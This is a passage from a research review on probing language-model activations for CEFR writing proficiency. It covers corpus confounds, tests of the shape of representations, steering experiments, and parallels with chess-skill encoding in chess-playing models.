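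Matsumura and Arase (2026), in *CEFR Level Assessment across Languages and Text Granularities*, took a more direct approach, fine-tuning a multilingual model to pull texts of the same level together, whatever their language, and push different levels apart. The model reached a macro-F1 of 0.728 on documents from UniversalCEFR, but the test documents came from the same pool as the training texts. When plotted, the documents and sentences from this collection formed several clusters, some containing mostly one level and others with the levels in order. On a single dataset of English sentences, the same method produced one largely ordered progression. The model seems to have kept separate scales for different languages or sources even after training meant to merge them, though the plotting method, t-SNE, can split continuous data into clusters, and the paper doesn't identify what the texts in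 each cluster have in common.

I still think it is more likely that the probes missed a shared signal than that the activations don't contain one. Language models encode parts of speech well enough for a linear probe to read them from single tokens. If a direction w gives a high value for nouns, then applying w to the average of an essay's activations gives roughly the share of nouns in the essay. Mean pooling should therefore preserve simple grammatical proportions, though not the counts of longer sequences. E5-Large, which had the highest score on unseen corpora, uses mean pooling. (So does Llama-Embed-Nemotron, which did no better than the models that use the last token.)

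Nothing in training makes a probe rely on these proportions rather than on the language or topic of an essay, as long as all of them help to predict the levels. Its failure on a new corpus then reflects what it learned from a confounded dataset, and is weak evidence about what else the activations contain.

### One grade for several abilities

The remaining explanation is that an overall level combines several abilities, and no single scale can represent them all. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan lean towards this view. MERLIN's graders rated overall proficiency and six separate aspects of it:

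- grammatical accuracy
- orthographic control, such as spelling and punctuation
- vocabulary range
- vocabulary control
- coherence and cohesion
- sociolinguistic appropriateness, such as the right degree of formality

Rama and Vajjala report that correlations between these ratings range from 0.2 to 0.8, depending on the pair and the language. No single aspect consistently tracks the overall level. Rating errors lower such correlations, so the abilities themselves are probably more closely correlated than the ratings are.

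If raters in different corpora weight the abilities differently, a probe that perfectly recovers the grades in one corpus will be partly wrong in another. Suppose one set of raters gives a weight of 0.8 to vocabulary range and 0.2 to accuracy, and another set does the reverse. If the two abilities vary equally and have a correlation of r, the two sets of grades have a correlation of

$$\frac{0.32 + 0.68\,r}{0.68 + 0.32\,r}$$

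This is 0.61 when r is 0.2, 0.79 when r is 0.5, and 0.92 when r is 0.8. Even with such an extreme difference in weights, the grades would agree with each other better than the probes' predictions agreed with the levels in unseen corpora. Multiple abilities may well contribute to the problem, but different standards, shortcuts or badly estimated weights must contribute too.

Chi and colleagues found some evidence that certain abilities transfer more easily than others. For each trait and prompt, they computed the direction from low-scoring to high-scoring essays. The directions for language and narrativity were fairly similar across prompts, with cosines mostly above 0.7. The directions for other traits varied much more, and the one for content depended heavily on the prompt. A probe for one well-defined ability might therefore work on a new corpus where a probe for the overall level does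 not.

MERLIN's separate ratings make this easy to test. A researcher could train a probe for each aspect on German essays and test it on Italian and Czech ones. It would favour several scales over one if the probes for grammatical accuracy and vocabulary range transferred much better than the probe for overall level. A similar test is possible within English using *ICLE++*, which has ten trait scores for essays that are all persuasive.

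### Taking the corpus out of the data

Balancing the corpora would remove the link between corpus and level. B1 is the only level at which all nine have more than 100 essays, so the researcher would have to drop some corpora and levels. Six corpora have at least 59 essays at each of A2, B1 and B2: ELLE, CEFR-ASAG, COPLE2, PEAPL2, and the German and Czech parts of MERLIN. Taking 59 essays from each corpus at each level gives 1,062 essays in five languages. Every corpus would then have the same average level and spread of levels, which would also make QWK comparable between them. With so few essays, the researcher would need to reduce the activations to a few dozen dimensions before training the probe. The researcher should also check whether the results change without COPLE2, because its labels may be wrong.

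Another option keeps all the essays but removes the corpus from the activations. The averages of nine corpora differ along at most eight directions. If the columns of V are perpendicular unit vectors that span those directions, then

$$h' = h - V V^{\top} h$$

gives all nine corpora the same average activation, so a linear probe can no longer move a whole corpus up or down. If the in-distribution score fell sharply, the probe had relied on those differences. The projection would also remove real differences in average proficiency, and an MLP might still recognise a corpus from the spread of its activations. In a leave-one-corpus-out test, the researcher should compute V from the training corpora only.

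A simple check for the unseen corpus is to subtract its average activation and add the average of the training essays, an adjustment that requires no labels. With a linear probe, this shifts every prediction by the same amount, so their order doesn't change. A large rise in QWK would mean that the probe had ranked the essays reasonably well but put the whole corpus at the wrong level.

Topic is harder to remove because it varies within a corpus. In *Investigating Linguistic Abilities of LLMs for Native Language Identification*, Uluslu and Schneider (2025) replaced the content words in learners' texts and asked models to identify the writer's first language. Accuracy dropped considerably at first, but fine-tuned models learned to use sentence structure instead and worked well on texts from other domains. The same replacement would show how much a proficiency probe depends on topic, but it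 would also remove evidence of vocabulary, which is part of proficiency.

Allkivi's main dataset keeps the task fixed. Its 270 texts are all personal letters, with 120 at A2, 90 at B1 and 60 at B2. A researcher could train a probe on other languages and then use it to rank letters of similar length. If the probe still placed the B2 letters above the A2 ones, neither text type nor length could explain the result.

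## Testing the shape directly, and whether the model uses it

A probe that ranked those letters correctly would have found something that carries over between languages, but the ranking wouldn't show whether the encoding is straight, curved or clustered, or whether the model uses it. Several recent methods test these questions directly, by comparing specific shapes or by changing the activations and checking whether the output changes. Researchers developed them on arithmetic, dates and chess, where the values are exact, and some would work poorly on a concept with only five levels.

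### Four tests of one concept

*Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, from November 2026, splits the usual claim about a probe into four: a concept is decodable, its activations form a particular shape, the shape belongs to that concept and not to a related one, and the model's output depends on the shape. The researchers tested all four claims on GPT-J 6B, Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B as the models added and multiplied two-digit numbers. Arithmetic suits this because every intermediate quantity has a known value. For example, in 23 × 17 = 391, the units digits multiply to 21, which determines both the last digit of the answer and the carry. The researchers recorded the activation at the equals sign and kept only problems that the model solved.

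The decodability test computes the centroid for each value of the concept and looks for directions along which the centroids differ. It then shuffles the values among the problems 1,000 times. A direction passes if the centroids vary along it more than they do in 99% of the shuffles, and the concept counts as decodable if at least one direction passes. The test is lenient because it doesn't require a probe to predict accurately on new problems.

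The surviving directions give each activation a short list of coordinates, z. A candidate shape is a set of functions φ(v) that places each value v on a curve. A circle uses a sine and a cosine of v, a line uses v itself, and a helix uses all three. The method assumes that

$$z = W^{\top}\phi(v) + \text{noise}$$

where W can rotate, stretch or flatten the shape. Instead of picking the best W, the researchers average the probability of the data over all possible values of W. The result is the shape's evidence. A flexible shape spreads its probability over many arrangements, so it beats a simple one only if the data need the flexibility. The winner must also beat a plain cubic curve by at least 5 in log evidence, which means making the data about 150 times as probable.

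A shape found this way may still belong to another concept. The last digit of 391 depends entirely on the product 21, so any pattern in the digit's centroids could come from the product. The researchers therefore list each concept's related concepts in advance, remove their directions from the activations, and fit the shape again. If g is the shape's lead over the cubic curve before the removal and g<sup>⊥</sup> is its lead afterwards, they compute

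$$\Delta = g - g^{\perp}$$

They call the shape "owned" if Δ is negative, meaning the lead grew, and "inherited" otherwise. This rule is strict, since a shape that keeps 95% of its lead still counts as inherited. The removal can also delete directions that belong to the concept itself, and an incomplete list of related concepts can make an inherited shape look owned.

In the last test, the researchers replace the part of the activations that lies in the shape's directions with its average, and measure the change in the correct answer's logit (its score before the model converts scores to probabilities). They count the shape as used if this change differs by at least 0.5 from the change caused by doing the same with an equal number of random directions. This test is fairly easy to pass, because random directions contain almost none of the variation in the activations.

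### Results for arithmetic

The researchers reached a separate verdict for each "cell", a combination of one model, task, layer, concept and one of three ways of preprocessing the activations.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Decodable | 1,445 of 1,620 cells without preprocessing (89%) |
| Shape | A ribbon or a torus in all 338 strongly supported comparisons |
| Owned | 253 of 1,330 cells (19%) |
| Used | 41% of owned shapes and 42% of inherited ones |
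| All four | 46 of 1,330 cells (3.5%) |

A ribbon here is a helix whose radius changes with the value, and a torus combines two circles. In multiplication, the last digit of the answer inherited its shape in all 30 cells that had a verdict, as expected from the arithmetic.

The sum of the two tens digits in GPT-J's addition is an example of an owned shape. At layer 20, it formed a ribbon with a lead of 29,580. Removing the directions for the two digits took away 70% of the variance, but the lead rose to 55,758. Replacing the values along the ribbon's directions with their average lowered the model's accuracy by 35.5 percentage points. This suggests GPT-J encodes the sum separately from the digits and its answers depend on it.

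The ownership rule is harsh, the 46 cells had to reach the strictest grade of evidence for their shape, and many cells repeat the same concept at another layer or with different preprocessing, so the result does not mean that 96.5% of probe results are wrong. The more useful finding is that owned and inherited shapes were about equally likely to affect the output, so whether a shape is owned or inherited is little help in predicting whether the model uses it.

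Even a well-supported shape did not account for everything the model used. Replacing all the decodable directions lowered accuracy by 12.6 points on average, while replacing only the shape's directions lowered it by 7.7, or 61% as much.

### Scoring rival shapes by distance

A simpler method starts from the distances that each shape implies. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, choose an ideal distance d<sub>ij</sub> for every pair of texts, based on their labels. They then look for a linear projection W of the activations x that reproduces those distances, by minimising

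$$\sum_{i<j}\bigl(\lVert W(x_i-x_j)\rVert^2-d_{ij}^2\bigr)^2$$

The score, called stress, comes from texts that the method did not use to fit W:

$$S=\frac{\sum_{i<j}\bigl(\lVert W(x_i-x_j)\rVert-d_{ij}\bigr)^2}{\sum_{i<j}d_{ij}^2}$$

Lower stress means a better fit. For proficiency, one could rescale the five levels to run from 0 to 1. The method's formulas then give these ideal distances from A1:

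| Shape | To A2 | To B1 | To B2 | To C+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Half circle | 0.77 | 1.41 | 1.85 | 2.00 |
| Full circle | 1.41 | 2.00 | 1.41 | 0.00 |
| Separate clusters | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Only the relative distances matter, because W can rescale all of them. If the levels lie on a line, C+ is four times as far from A1 as A2 is. If they lie on a half circle, it is 2.6 times as far. If they form separate clusters, A2 and C+ are equally far from A1.

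Tiblias and colleagues gave several small and mid-sized models short descriptions of three people, each with a date or time, followed by a question about them. In the instruction-tuned models, calendar dates fitted a circle best, durations fitted a line with logarithmic spacing, and twentieth-century events fitted a half circle. Durations fitted far worse when the labels were assigned at random, so the method doesn't find a good fit in just any data.

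The same dates formed a circle at the last token when the prompt ended by asking who was oldest, but formed clusters when it asked who was born in summer. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan's instruction to assess the CEFR level might likewise have produced clusters, while a model that was only discussing an essay's topic could still encode proficiency along a curve.

The scores of rival shapes were often very close, so Tiblias and colleagues resampled the data 500 times to choose the best one. They suggest that a model may hold several valid shapes at once. But when a concept has few values, the scores could also be close because W can fit many shapes. Five centroids in general position span four dimensions, and some linear projection can map them onto a line, a half circle or any other arrangement. If the essays at each level were tightly grouped, every shape would therefore fit almost perfectly.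 When the prompt asked about cold months, which sorts the dates into only a few groups, clusters fit best in four models, a logarithmic half circle in three and a logarithmic line in one.

A smaller technical problem is that Tiblias and colleagues project onto three dimensions, which can fit at most four equally distant clusters. Five clusters need four dimensions, so using three for the CEFR levels would bias the test against the cluster hypothesis.

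### Why five levels are too few

When a concept has six or fewer values, the four-stage procedure raises the required lead from 5 to 10, so the winning shape must make the data about 22,000 times as probable as the cubic curve does.

For proficiency, that wouldn't help much. Counting a constant term, the cubic curve has four adjustable parts in each direction, the torus has five and the ribbon has six. A torus or ribbon can therefore usually pass through any five centroids, while the cubic will usually miss them slightly. If its typical miss along one direction is δ and the essays at each level have a spread of σ, the better fit raises the log evidence by about

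$$\frac{N\delta^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

With all 6,049 essays, this reaches 10 when δ is only 6% of σ, ignoring the penalty for the extra parts. Differences between corpora could easily cause a miss of that size, since three quarters of the A1 essays are in Portuguese. The procedure could then report strong evidence for a ribbon, even though a spiral makes little sense for language proficiency.

A straight line has the opposite problem, because the cubic includes it as a special case. The line can have higher evidence than the cubic only because it is simpler, and it might not reach a lead of 10 even if the levels lie in a straight row. In the arithmetic study, the line did not have the highest evidence in any of the 1,457 cells with a fitted shape. For proficiency, it would make more sense to compare a line, a gentle arc and five centroids with unconstrained positions.

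Working within one corpus would remove the differences between corpora, but some levels would have too few essays, because the procedure drops any level with fewer than 30. The Italian part of MERLIN has 29 essays at A1 and two at B2, so only A2 and B1 would remain, and two centroids can't test the shape because they always lie on a line. Only COPLE2, PEAPL2 and the German part of MERLIN have at least 30 essays at all five levels, and COPLE2's labels may be wrong.

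The best remedy is a finer score for each essay. The unrounded rater averages behind ZAEBUC and CEFR-ASAG would divide each step between levels into thirds. Falko's test points are also finer, but they don't measure the quality of the text. In a new study, judges could compare the essays two at a time, which would be worth the effort because it would give an even finer scale.

### Where borderline essays fall

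Finer scores would allow a direct test of whether the levels form separate clusters or lie on a continuous manifold. If the manifold is continuous, essays that raters place between B1 and B2 should have activations between those two groups. If the levels form clusters, most of these activations should fall inside one group or the other.

A researcher could measure an essay's position between the two centroids as

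$$t=\frac{(h-\mu_{B1})\cdot(\mu_{B2}-\mu_{B1})}{\lVert\mu_{B2}-\mu_{B1}\rVert^2}$$

which is 0 at the B1 centroid and 1 at the B2 centroid. The average position of the borderline essays would not settle the question. It would be 0.5 if they all lay halfway between the groups, and also if half of them were in each group.

The spread is more informative. Suppose the B1 and B2 centroids are one unit apart, and clear essays at each level have a standard deviation of s around their own centroid. Borderline essays should have a variance of about s² if they lie on a continuum, or s² + 0.25 if they split evenly between two clusters. If s is 0.5, the split doubles the variance. If s is 1, neighbouring levels overlap heavily and the split raises the variance by only a quarter, so a researcher would need about 130 borderline essays for the difference to reach two standard errors.

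The centroids should come from clear essays that are not used in the test itself. Each activation has thousands of numbers, so the line between two centroids partly reflects chance differences between the essays used to compute them. Those essays will look well separated along the line, while new essays, including borderline ones, will fall closer to the middle. This could make two clusters look like a continuum.

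Rater errors also make the test harder to interpret. An average of 3.33 may mean that an essay is slightly above B1, or that one of three raters misjudged a typical B1 essay. An essay with excellent vocabulary and poor grammar could also get an average between two levels without resembling either. Tiblias and colleagues avoided comparable difficulties by leaving out expressions such as "later" and "next week", which have no exact position in time, but every CEFR level is vague in this way.

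### Steering along a line and along a curve

The shape matters if someone wants to change a model's output. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, from May 2026, compares two ways of moving between values in Llama 3.1 8B. The model answered questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" while the researchers altered its activations at layer 28 of 32. To move from Monday to Thursday, they replaced the activation with each of 50 points in turn, either along a straight line between the two days' centroids or along a smooth curve fitted through the centroids of all seven days. They averaged the resulting answer probabilities over 16 prompts.

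Along the curve, the most likely answer changed from Monday to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday, while along the straight path probability jumped between non-adjacent days. Near the middle of some straight paths, unrelated words became more likely than any single answer from the concept.

To measure how natural the outputs were, the researchers also fitted a curve through the model's unaltered answer probabilities. They then computed how far each path's outputs strayed from it:

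$$E=\int_0^1 \min_q\Bigl(-\ln\sum_i\sqrt{p_i(t)\,q_i}\Bigr)\,dt$$

p(t) is the set of answer probabilities at point t on the path, and q ranges over the curve of natural outputs. Lower values are better.

| Concept | Curved path | Straight path |
|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The curved path did 2.8 times better on average. The researchers also ran the experiment in reverse, choosing a natural sequence of outputs and searching for activations that would produce it. These activations were closer to the fitted curve than a straight line was, though the match was weaker for ages than for the other concepts.

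This is good evidence that straight steering can fail when a concept has a curved encoding. It is weaker evidence that the space between centroids is continuous, because the curved path passes through the centroids for Tuesday and Wednesday by design. A useful control would be a path of straight segments from each day to the next, which would visit the same centroids. If it worked equally well, seven separate states would also explain the result.

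All four concepts are also much simpler than proficiency. The model's answer is a day, month, letter or age, so one token shows whether the steering worked, whereas proficiency shows only over a whole passage. The researchers say they have not yet tested abstract concepts or longer outputs.

A tidy shape may also matter less to a model's performance than it seems. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B only to place numbers on more perfect circles, not to produce the right answers. Its accuracy at adding months rose from 36.3% to 73.3%. But when they copied the improved circles into the original model's activations, accuracy reached only 37.3%, and copying random directions did about as well. The training had evidently changed something else that the improvement depended on.

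### Skill in chess models

Chess skill is probably the closest well-studied parallel to writing proficiency. Both come in degrees, belong to the person who produced the text, and affect what comes next in it. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained small language models to predict the next character in text records of 16 million games from the website Lichess. The models were not given the players' Elo ratings, the standard measure of chess strength.

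A linear probe on the larger model distinguished players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached 69.3% on a model with random weights, so part of the signal was available without training the model. Predicting the exact rating was harder. The average error was 150 points, compared with 215 for the random model, in a dataset where most games fell between 1550 and 1900.

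Karvonen then averaged the activations from 2,000 high-skill games and from 2,000 low-skill games, and used the difference between the two averages as a skill direction. Karvonen used the probe's weights as a second skill direction. Adding or subtracting a skill direction changed how often the larger model beat the chess program Stockfish at its weakest setting.

| Starting position | Unchanged | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
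|---|---|---|---|
| Standard board | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| Board after 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

The rise from 16.7% to 43.2% after adding the skill direction is much better evidence than the drop after subtracting it, because damaging a model in almost any way should make it play worse, although over 98% of its moves remained legal after the subtraction. Karvonen suggests that after 20 random moves, the model predicts the moves of weak players, and that adding the skill direction counteracts this.

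So a language model can learn a writer's skill without labels, encode it where a linear probe can find it, and use it in its output. This makes a proficiency direction in a text-generating model more plausible. It doesn't show that skill levels lie along a straight line, because Karvonen left players rated between 1550 and 2050 out of the main probe. An equivalent study of essays would compare only beginners with advanced writers, and a straight line can always be drawn between two groups, wherever the intermediate writers fall.

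A model can also encode more than its output shows. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied Maia-2, a model that predicts the move a human of a given rating would make. They gave it the same positions at 11 rating settings, choosing positions where a low setting produced a serious mistake and a high setting the best move. Linear probes for 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, averaged about 96% accuracy, and accuracy for a typical concept varied by only 0.57 points across the settings. Probes trained at one setting also worked at the others.

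Jiao and colleagues then retrained only the last layer, separately for each of 71 concepts, to choose the best move. At the lowest ratings, the share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. The share reached 80.0% even when they trained that layer only on activations from the highest setting. Without retraining, amplifying features related to each concept raised the share to 42.7%, compared with 16.3% for random features.

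They conclude that Maia-2 keeps its knowledge at low rating settings but uses it differently. The retraining results support this better than the probes do. Maia-2 processes the board before the rating has any influence, so probes could probably find some information about threats at every setting, whether or not the model used it well.

In a language tutor, a probe could therefore find advanced grammar in the activations while the model writes simple sentences for a beginner. To monitor the difficulty of the output, a developer would need to train the probe on texts the tutor wrote at different levels and check its predictions against human ratings. Jiao and colleagues did not test language models, and they note that proficiency and knowledge are harder to measure in language than in chess.

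### The four questions applied to proficiency

Only the question of decodability has a reasonably clear answer. Proficiency levels are decodable in the corpora used for training, where every type of probe beat the length-based baseline on average. The levels would almost certainly pass the four-stage procedure's test too, because it requires only that their centroids differ more than they would by chance. On unseen corpora, the probes beat the baseline only slightly on average, so it is unclear how much of what they decode is proficiency.

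The shape of the proficiency representation remains unknown. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan tested it indirectly, by comparing probe scores, and the direct methods require labels with more than five levels.

It is also unclear how much of the probes' signal comes from proficiency itself, though their poor transfer suggests that much of it comes from the language, task and source of the essays. A first test would be to remove the average differences between corpora from the activations. Length and text type are harder to remove because they are partly signs of proficiency, so researchers should report results with and without removing them.

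There is no evidence yet on whether models use the proficiency direction. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan did not alter any activations, and their embedding models don't generate text. One could still remove the direction from such a model's activations and test whether that changes which texts get similar embeddings.

A text-generating model would allow a better test, similar to Karvonen's. A researcher could add the direction at several strengths and ask raters to grade the resulting texts without knowing which strength was used. If the direction works along the whole scale, the grades should rise through A2, B1 and B2, even among texts of the same length. If the grades jump from A1 to C1, or the writing becomes incoherent at intermediate strengths, the researcher could try a path through the centroids instead.
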